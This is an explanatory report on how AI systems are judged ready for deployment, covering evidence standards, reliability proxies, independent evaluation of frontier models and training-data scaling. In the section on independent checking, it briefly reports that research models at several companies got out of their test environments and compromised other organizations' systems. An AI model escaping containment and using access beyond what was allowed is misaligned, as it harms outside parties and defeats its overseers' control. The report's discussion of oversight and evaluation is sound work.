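# Evaluating whether an AI system is ready for deployment: evidence standards and reliability proxies

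## What it means to call an AI system ready for deployment

Deployment readiness is the judgement that an AI system, used in a stated way under stated oversight, will fail rarely enough to justify using it. Reviewers most want to know the system's reliability, which is how dependably it does its task without failure under stated conditions over a stated amount of use. Engineers usually express reliability as a failure rate, the probability of a failure per case, per hour or per mile of use. Reviewers have to judge readiness before the system has a record in the job, so they work from indirect signs of reliability. Each field has its own evidence standards, which are rules or customs about what kind of evidence, and how much, a claim of readiness needs.

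### Who decides

The company that built the system usually makes the first decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes three tiers of staff who take part at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. The owner of each testing method writes a report on the proposed release, a steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The Board also sets the terms of the release. It can exclude dense fog from the permitted conditions, phase the rollout, cap the miles the fleet may drive and divide those miles among cities. The cap matters because expected harm grows with use. At a rate of one serious crash per million miles, a fleet limited to 100,000 miles would be expected to have 0.1 serious crashes.

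OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar approval process. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. "Deployment" can also mean several things inside one company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for models in research, in use by its own staff, and in use by the public, so a model could be ready for one of these stages but not the next.

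Regulators also decide whether a system is ready for deployment. In a letter dated November 21, 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an amendment to Waymo's deployment. Waymo attached the letter and a map of the approved operating area to a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The department had separately approved the vehicle model.

A hospital that buys an AI product must also decide whether the product is ready for use there, and must deal with the consequences when it fails. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) describes uses of AI that technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health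 and other health systems have refused.

Finally, outside evaluators contribute evidence to other people's decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators of the company's models, safeguards and monitoring.

### The parts of a readiness claim

Different people may mean different things by "ready". A claim that a system is ready is incomplete until the speaker specifies the system and its version, the task, the operational profile (the situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs), the oversight, the tolerated failure rate and the confidence required. For example, a complete claim about a hypothetical driving program might be that version 12, carrying passengers on the surface streets of one city in its usual mix of traffic and weather, with no one at the wheel and remote staff on call, causes an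 injury less than once per million miles, and that the evidence supports this bound at 95% confidence.

The US National Research Council gave an early statement of this approach in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study of how to judge software that people's lives or livelihoods depend on. Its committee asked for "three Es": explicit claims, evidence and expertise. It wanted explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A developer should therefore state which properties the system will have, to what level, and on what assumptions about its surroundings.

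The claim should name the system's version because, in the Council's words, "a modified system is a new system". A local change can alter the behaviour of code that nobody touched. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) likewise requires a fresh determination for a software upgrade, a major hardware change, the removal of the trained operator or a significant expansion of the operating area. AI products have more parts that can change than older software did. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists the prompt, policy, model, tools, skills and workflow, and holds that a change to any of them may invalidate earlier evidence. The claim should also cover the whole product, because the same model flaw can have different effects in different products. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed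 to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), gives the example of a language model's tendency to make things up, which may produce a false historical fact in general use and a refund policy that the company never had in a customer-service chatbot.

A description of the task includes what counts as a failure, and different failures deserve different limits. The National Research Council gives the example of a rail signal. A wrong "stop" only delays trains, so one every 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous operation, might be tolerable. A wrong "go" can kill, so the Council set its limit at one every 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous operation.

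The operational profile determines how often a system with a given failure rate per demand will fail. The Council describes a protection system for an industrial process that may fail once in every thousand demands. Assuming no more than 10 demands a year, that works out to one failure per century. If the plant turns out to call on the system 10 times a day, the same failure rate will produce three or four failures a year. In such a case, the Council advises taking the system out of service, or protecting it in some other way, until someone has re-examined the argument using the new numbers.

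The error rate also depends on human oversight. Suppose that a chatbot drafts refund decisions, that one draft in 1,000 is badly wrong, and that a clerk catches nine out of ten bad drafts. Customers then receive one badly wrong decision in every 10,000. If the clerk grows used to good drafts and catches only half of the bad ones, the rate rises to one in 2,000. This is why the Council treats operators as components of the system wherever a claim relies on them, and wants the evidence to include the probability that they will act as required.

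Setting the tolerated failure rate is difficult. Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation, but Favarò and colleagues publish no figures because, they argue, industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Where no standard exists, Singapore AISI suggests comparing a system with its predecessor, with people doing the same work or with similar products. It also suggests listing failures that are unacceptable at any rate, then fixing and retesting until none appears. This second method is a sensible way to run a test programme, but evaluators still need to set a tolerated rate, because a clean retest shows only that the failures are rare, and how rare depends on the amount of testing.

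A confidence level is how often a statistical method would give a correct bound on the failure rate if reviewers repeated the testing many times. It describes the strength of the evidence about the system, not how often the system fails. For example, a run of 100 cases and a run of 100,000 may both contain zero failures, but the longer run is much stronger evidence that the failure rate is low.

### Reliability, capability, accuracy and safety

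People often mistake evidence of other properties, especially capability, for evidence of reliability. An AI agent, meaning a language model that takes actions through software tools, may be capable enough to book a complicated trip correctly in nine attempts out of ten. But if its attempts are independent, its chance of completing ten bookings without a failure is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Pan and colleagues point out that benchmark accuracy measures what a system can do but not how consistently it will do it, which is why researchers have begun to build separate reliability metrics for agents.

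Average accuracy is flawed in a different way, because it counts every mistake equally and weights each kind of case by how often it appeared in the test. Two programs that each read 98 out of 100 chest X-rays correctly get the same score, even if one overlooks old, healed rib fractures and the other overlooks collapsed lungs.

Safety concerns harm, and a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind and slid on a film of water. The aircraft's software kept reverse thrust off until both landing gears were under compression, which the designers took as the sign that the plane was on the ground. Nine seconds passed before reverse thrust came on. The plane overran the runway and hit an embankment, and a pilot died. According to the National Research Council, the software met its specification flawlessly. The opposite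 case is a radiotherapy machine that keeps shutting itself down. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, an article that builds on the Council's study, observes that such a machine may become unavailable but must never give a patient an overdose. Frequent shutdowns make the machine unreliable, but not dangerous in the way an overdose would be.

The Warsaw accident also shows that any mistake in the definition of failure carries over into the reliability figure. The software had a perfect record of following its written rule about landing gear, but on that landing it failed to meet the pilots' need for reverse thrust whenever the plane was on the ground. The Council therefore wants claims to describe effects in the world (the plane can brake, the patient gets the right dose) rather than signals inside the machine.

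### Evidence, and what stands in for it

Once the claim is explicit, it needs support. The National Research Council asked developers for a "dependability case", an argument that the required properties follow from the system and the stated assumptions. A safety case is similar. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Council thought that testing alone would usually be insufficient because software lacks the continuity of physical materials. A beam that holds at two loads will very likely hold at the loads between them, but a program can handle two inputs and fail on a third that looks much like them. Developers would therefore also have to analyze the software itself. The Council prescribed no particular method for this analysis, so developers need enough expertise to choose methods that suit the problem. It conceded that meeting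 the standard would be difficult even with the best practice of the day, and that society might have to simplify some systems or go without them.

For current AI the analysis is harder still. Pan and colleagues note that older expert systems reasoned by explicit rules, which a reviewer could inspect. A generative model produces a written chain of reasoning that may not reflect how it reached its answer. With less to learn from inspection, reviewers lean more heavily on reliability proxies. A reliability proxy is something easy to observe that people take as a sign of reliability. Three of them recur across driverless cars, medicine and language models:

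- training data scale, the number of examples, or amount of text, images or driving, from which a system learned;
- testing history, the record of trials, pilots and earlier use, with the failures seen in them;
- evaluation coverage, the share of the situations and hazards of real use that the tests include.

It is worth checking whether any proxy varies with reliability, and whether it still does once people are rewarded for raising it.

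For decades, certifiers of older software used good development practice as a proxy for good software. The National Research Council found that the two vary together, but too weakly for good practice to count as evidence of dependability, since even an organization with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* explains why it is hard to improve on an expert's impression of this relationship. The US road-safety agency records every fatal crash, about 40,000 a year at the time, and researchers can use those records to relate a car's design to its risk, but the software industry had nothing comparable. Pan and colleagues find a similar gap for AI in 2026. People report incidents but rarely record the amount of use in which they occurred, so the number of incidents can't be turned into a failure rate. It is difficult to show that a proxy tracks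 reliability because so few people have measured reliability.

As for rewards, the Council pointed to DO-178, an avionics standard that requires very thorough test coverage for the most critical software. It warned that such standards can lead to a culture in which producers follow the rules and then claim their product is dependable without direct evidence. This is the committee's judgement, and it does not show that the standard made aircraft software worse. But the same thing could happen with AI. A company that wins permits by accumulating test miles can drive them on empty roads at noon, and a vendor that sells on the size of its training set can pad the set with near-copies. In either case the figure rises without any gain in reliability, even if the two had been correlated for years while nobody had a reason to inflate the figure.

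### An invented case file

A worked example helps show what each kind of evidence contributes. The hospital, the product and all the numbers are invented. The hospital is considering an AI system that checks patients' medication lists for errors, and its reviewers have assembled this file.

| Item | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Training data | 3 million records |
| Test result | 98% of 2,000 test cases right |
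| Rare cases in the test | 40 kinds of case appear exactly once among the 2,000 |
| Pilot | 10,000 cases with no serious error |
| Conditions of the pilot | The previous version of the system, at another hospital |
| Hospital's tolerance | One serious error in 10,000 cases |

The vendor describes the 2,000 cases as a held-out test set, meaning that its engineers kept them out of training and tuning and used them only to measure performance. A score of 98% means 40 wrong answers. It is a coincidence that this matches the number of kinds of case that appear once. The score counts all errors, whereas the hospital's limit applies to serious ones.

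The pilot involved different patients and prescribing habits, so the reviewers have to consider distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it handles in use. Their own claim is also incomplete, because the hospital has not yet decided how closely a pharmacist will check the system's output, or how confident it needs to be that the rate of serious errors is within its limit.

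## What regulators and developers accept as enough evidence

Whether the invented hospital's file is good enough depends on the evidence standard its reviewers apply. Most standards set a numerical limit on failures, require a comparison with a product already in use, prescribe processes and documents, or leave the developer to argue that the system is safe enough while someone else looks for flaws in the argument. Real rules often mix these four kinds, but it helps to consider them separately because each allows different reliability proxies, and a developer can pass each in a different way without having built a reliable system.

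### A numerical target

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety equipment, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Engineers who apply it decide how much risk the equipment has to remove, then assign the equipment one of four safety integrity levels. Each level is a range of tolerable failure rates, measured in failures per demand for equipment that acts only rarely and in dangerous failures per hour for equipment that works constantly.

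An annex to the standard lists how much failure-free history would qualify existing software for each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the figures, which look like this at 95% confidence:

| Level | Tolerable failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
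| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |

Reaching 99% confidence requires about 50% more operating history. The National Research Council's limit for a wrong "go" on a rail signal, one every 100 million hours, is the boundary between levels 3 and 4. A single copy of a program would take about 340,000 years to run for three billion hours, so only a very large fleet could collect that much history. The annex is guidance and does not bind anyone who follows the standard.

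The arithmetic in IEC 61508 also applies to the invented hospital, although the standard wasn't written for medication checkers. The hospital would tolerate one serious error in 10,000 cases. By the annex's figures, the vendor would need 30,000 consecutive cases without a serious error. The pilot covered 10,000 cases and used an older version.

Civil aviation has a better-known target. Under US and European guidance for large aircraft, any failure condition likely to destroy the plane should occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. The authorities derived this limit from accident records. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. The authorities then assumed that a plane has around 100 such failure conditions and divided the total equally among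 them, so the limit applies to each failure condition rather than to the whole aircraft.

Aviation regulators assess onboard software by how the developer wrote, reviewed and tested the code, and do not require anyone to show that it meets this figure by running it. DO-178C, the current edition of the avionics software standard, states that developing software to one of its levels does not imply a failure rate for that software. Whether an aircraft meets its numerical target is therefore judged partly by a process standard for its software. By contrast, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at level 4.

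Testing history is the main proxy accepted as evidence that a system meets a numerical target, and the amount of training data is not accepted at all. IEC 61508 calls for an assessor who is more independent of the design team at higher safety integrity levels, up to a separate organization at level 4. In aviation, the national authority certifies the aircraft but delegates much of the detailed checking to approved engineers who work for the manufacturer.

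A developer can meet a numerical target with unreliable software. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. A company running 100 copies over the same period would have logged about 3.5 million hours without a failure, enough for level 1 in the table, before all 100 copies failed together.

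A defender of the statistical approach can answer that a record containing no leap day does not match the operational profile, so it should never have qualified. That is fair, but it requires knowing in advance which features of the surroundings matter, which Daniels and Tudor argue is very difficult. They also conclude that many software reliability models deserve no confidence at all, a view that other specialists dispute. Whoever is right about those models, the leap-day example shows that the value of a count of hours depends on how varied the conditions were during those hours.

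### A comparison with an accepted product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical AI through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device the agency has already cleared, called the predicate. This means that the new device has the same intended use, and that any difference in technology leaves it at least as safe and effective. FDA staff review the submission, which Healthcare Brew (2025) notes does not normally include clinical data. By July 2025 the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to TechTarget.

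The route does not require a failure rate. In effect, a new product can rely on the testing history of an old one, supplemented by laboratory tests and often by results on stored patient data. If nobody measured how often the predicate fails, equivalence to it leaves the new product's failure rate unknown too. Performance can also worsen over a series of comparisons. Suppose each new product in a chain misses 10% more tumours than the one before it, a difference that could easily go undetected in a modest test. The fifth successor would miss 61% more than the original, even though every comparison along the way looked acceptable.

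There is still a serious case for lighter evidence. US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Those in the highest class normally need full premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials, while most 510(k) products are in the middle class. For 510(k) products, Congress told the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence it needs to make a decision. A trial takes time and money and delays patients' access to a useful product. It may add little information when the device closely resembles one with a long record, or when a doctor would catch its mistakes. Unlike a new implant, software that reads scans can also be tested without putting patients at risk, because its maker can use thousands of old scans with known diagnoses. The argument holds as long as the FDA has judged the risk correctly and the old scans resemble the ones the software will be used on.

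Researchers have assessed how the route has performed by looking at how much clinical evidence devices had at clearance and how many were later recalled by their manufacturers.

*Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports a *JAMA Network Open* analysis of 903 products, about three quarters of them for radiology. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 (55.9%) at the time of clearance. The other 398 had no available study, although companies may have run studies and left them out of the public record.

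In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched all 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. The team counted each pairing of a recall with a device as one event and found 182 events, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier work had found for 510(k) devices in general.

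The main finding is that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The estimate adjusts for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before or after the start of 2020. Clinical validation here means any test on patients or patient data that the FDA's public summary describes.

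Recalls are an imperfect measure of faults, because they happen only when somebody notices a fault and a company or regulator decides to act. The analysis also did not adjust for how heavily hospitals used each device, which matters for another finding, that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early, and call for further study. Larger companies might also have more units in use, giving people more chances to notice a fault. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on public validation reports, missed software fixes that nobody labelled a recall, and had little follow-up on devices cleared after 2022.

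Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on past records and 2.0 for those tested in a forward-looking trial. This is some reason to prefer clinical validation to none, but it isn't evidence that a trial is better than a good test on past records. The letter nonetheless proposes requiring forward-looking evaluation before clearance, or letting clearances lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. The second proposal seems better supported, given how many recalls came in the first year, and it would produce the record of actual use that the 510(k) route lacks.

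Most of the devices, 890 of 950, had no recall, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't establish how reliable they are. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the letter, told Healthcare Brew that users need to understand the difference between reported and real-world performance.

### Required processes and documents

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. It also treats AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, as high-risk. The company that places such a system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible.

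The duties most relevant to reliability concern data and performance. Data for training, tuning and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people and settings the system is for, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The provider must also record where the data came from and check it for gaps and biases. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, withstand faults and errors in its surroundings, and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

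The Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate. Providers must choose suitable measures and thresholds themselves before they test. A system that ranks job applicants and gets one in five wrong could in principle comply if its provider can defend that error rate as appropriate and states it in the instructions.

Training data, test results and coverage of the intended setting therefore all count as evidence. The quality and fit of the training data matter more than its size, although the Act does use the amount of training computation to pick out powerful general-purpose models for extra duties. A provider would have plenty to document about the vendor's 3 million records, but the hospital's file contains nothing yet about where they came from.

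For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. Independent bodies assess certain biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices. National authorities can later demand the documents and order changes or a withdrawal. If a provider follows official technical standards, authorities presume that the system complies with the requirements those standards cover.

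The 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Providers should check the current consolidated text for their deadline.

It is too early to know how well the AI Act's version of this approach works. The National Research Council had already found that good practice was too weak a proxy for reliability in older software. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* describes an FDA-certified radiotherapy machine that gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses in 2001 because its software was poorly engineered, though a single case is not enough to estimate how often certification fails.

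Certification can fail without any cheating, as the article explains in its discussion of Common Criteria, a certification scheme for computer security. The scheme concentrates on a product's security functions, such as its login system. Many attacks get in through functions that nobody thought of as related to security, so a developer can carefully meet every requirement and still ship a product that is easy to break into. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by making accuracy and robustness requirements in their own right. But it lets the provider decide what level of each is enough, so much depends on how hard the authorities press providers to justify their choices.

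### An argument that the developer must defend

The fourth kind of standard requires a safety case or something similar. It does not prescribe a method, and often does not prescribe a number either. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Britain's Ministry of Defence moved to this approach when it simplified its rules for buying software. Contractors had to supply a "software reliability case" for the system they delivered. They also had to include one with their bid, to justify the proposed design and show that they could produce the full case later.

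Any proxy is admissible here if it comes with a reason why it bears on the claim. The hospital's vendor could still cite its 10,000 clean cases, but it would have to explain why a pilot of the previous version at another hospital is evidence about the new version at this one.

An argument can be persuasive and still have a gap in it, so the article calls for a case that a certifier independent of both developer and customer can audit without relying on intuition to fill gaps. Checking the case should take much less effort than building it.

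In a recent example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report in August 2026 arguing, among other things, that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through the automation of AI research. That claim is about extreme harm rather than everyday reliability, but the form is the same. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it questioned a judgement behind that conclusion, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

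### How independent the checking of frontier models is

Most outsiders have no such access. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, developers hold nearly all the evidence. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses recent incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing these incidents themselves, but nobody outside could have discovered or verified what had happened.

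Outside checking also depends on the developers' consent. The industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), wrote that developers "may" engage third-party assessors, and recommended the practice "where appropriate". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a system that relies on companies volunteering. California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit, which would be a problem for a mandate. Huo's September 2026 NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

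Money is one reason to doubt an evaluator's independence. Under the test in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard to achieve. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Even an evaluator that is independent of every company it examines could lack the public's trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its effort into the risks of advanced AI.

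The larger argument in 2026 has been over access for outside evaluators, who used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst failures may occur while staff use a model inside the company, and too narrow, because many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, an evaluator that stands to gain from the change, wants outsiders to work inside the companies with an employee's access. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised something close to that.

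Anthropic went first, giving a team from METR employee-like access in October. The team had six members, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic gave up any veto over what the team publishes but kept a right to redact confidential information. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that this right does not extend to findings that are merely unfavourable.

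The first results show how much that right can matter. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers, which may well be a good reason. Readers still have to take METR's word for the link between evidence and conclusion, but they know this because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. Redaction need not be this extensive. Earlier in the year, METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

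OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, and says the access is not "employee-like". Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant more access when asked. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

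Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal. One limit, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo explaining in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he argues that it falls well short of the September promise. He is least convinced by the arrangement with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, because its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to him much like contract work.

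NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks talking to staff is important because it reveals what an evaluator has failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

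Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people above all. But he told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize colleagues who have become friends. Both points seem right to some degree, so useful safeguards limit attachment without cutting off conversation. The protocols OpenAI published with its programme include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

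Control over publication may prove the more serious restriction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI proposed for assessors in September give a company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. That delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. The rule that Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally is harder to justify, because Apollo Research's case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the danger from such models. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but outsiders will have no way to judge whether it should have done so.

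## The amount of training data as evidence of reliability

None of the standards described so far gives much weight to the size of a training set, but vendors still put the figure in their files. The invented hospital's file opens with 3 million training records. A vendor who offers that number as evidence is relying on an argument like this:

1. More training data lowers a model's average error on cases like the ones it learned from.
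2. A lower average error on such cases means fewer errors in use.
3. A system that makes fewer errors in use is ready.

The claim about average error is largely true. Most of the argument's problems are in the inference from average error to errors in use. The final step does not follow either, because a product can make fewer errors than it used to and still make too many. The hospital tolerates one serious error in 10,000 cases, so a fall from fifty to twenty would not be enough.

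### What ten times more data buys

The best evidence that data lowers average error comes from language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 of them on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, a token being a word or part of a word. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token on average. For a model of fixed size, the loss follows a curve of this form:

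L = E + B/D^β

L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, partly because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. Researchers estimate the constants B and β from the training runs. B sets how much loss a shortage of data adds, and β sets how quickly that added loss shrinks as the data grows. The full equation has another term for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. E includes that term here because it is constant when the model's size is fixed.

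Ten times as much training data divides the loss term B/D^β by 10^β. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated β at about 0.285, which would cut the term by 48%. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and got a β of 0.366, which would cut it by 57%. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

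As training data grows, the total loss falls by a much smaller percentage than the part caused by limited data. By the corrected equation, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.075 comes from limited data. Ten times more data would lower the total to about 1.93, a drop of 2%. Starting from 5 billion tokens, the same tenfold increase would lower the loss by 0.34, about eight times as much. A very small training set is therefore a warning sign, but enlarging an already large one makes less difference.

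Engineers who need high reliability usually think in factors of ten, as in the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. Cutting a system's failure rate to a tenth would take about 540 times as much data, even on the generous assumption that the rate shrinks exactly as the data term does.

Still, more data does improve models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their equation by building Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tasks.

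Forecasts of how much more data will help are less reliable than their smooth curves make them appear. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard method often misses the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. A reviewer should ask for the measured performance of the finished model and treat projections from smaller models with suspicion.

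### Records that count for less than one

The 2022 equation assumes that every token is new. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models with up to 16 passes over the same text. Repetition helped at first, then helped less, and eventually made the models worse, which happened sooner with larger models.

One of their comparisons shows how misleading a raw count of training tokens can be. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best choice under the 2022 equation was a 700-million-parameter model trained on the data ten times. Under their own equation, it was a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained on the data three times. The larger model predicted text better, with a perplexity (another measure of prediction error) of 17.7 against 20.4, even though it had processed only 1.5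 billion tokens and the smaller one had processed 5 billion.

Near-copies in a hospital dataset probably have a similar effect. If the vendor's 3 million records are a year of monthly renewals for 250,000 patients, the training data is far less varied than 3 million unrelated records would be.

Wrong labels also reduce a dataset's effective size. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) builds on a classical result about yes-or-no labels. If each label has an independent chance η of being wrong, D examples are about as useful as D(1−2η)² correctly labeled ones. When η is one half, the labels are random and the data is useless. If 10% of the vendor's labels were wrong, its 3 million records would be equivalent to about 1.92 million clean ones, and at 30% to about 480,000. About 56% more data offsets an error rate of 10%. In the paper's experiments on translation and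 text prediction, which used seven levels of added noise, models also tolerated moderate corruption fairly well.

That reassurance applies only to random mistakes. If the pharmacists who labelled the records habitually failed to flag one dangerous combination of drugs, the model would learn to treat the combination as safe, and more records labelled the same way would only reinforce the error.

### How average error can fall without making a system reliable

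Common cases largely determine a model's average error, but many serious failures come from rare ones. If one patient in 10,000 takes a dangerous drug combination that the model always misses, fixing this would raise the model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, even though these misses alone would use up the hospital's whole tolerance for serious errors. The vendor's records should contain about 300 examples of that combination, which may be enough to learn from. A combination that occurs once in a million records would appear about three times on average, with a 5% chance of not appearing at all.

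Models also agree less with one another on rare cases. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The models agreed less about infrequent words than about frequent ones, and when two models give different probabilities for the same word, at least one must be wrong. The smaller models' predictions diverged during training and never converged again.

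A large amount of training data also doesn't show that a model will be reliable under distribution shift, when the data it encounters in use differ from its training data. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It performed well on data from the hospital where it was trained and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. More X-rays from the first hospital would have improved its performance there, but not necessarily at the others. Even within one hospital, a model may do badly on an under-represented group of patients while its overall accuracy stays high.

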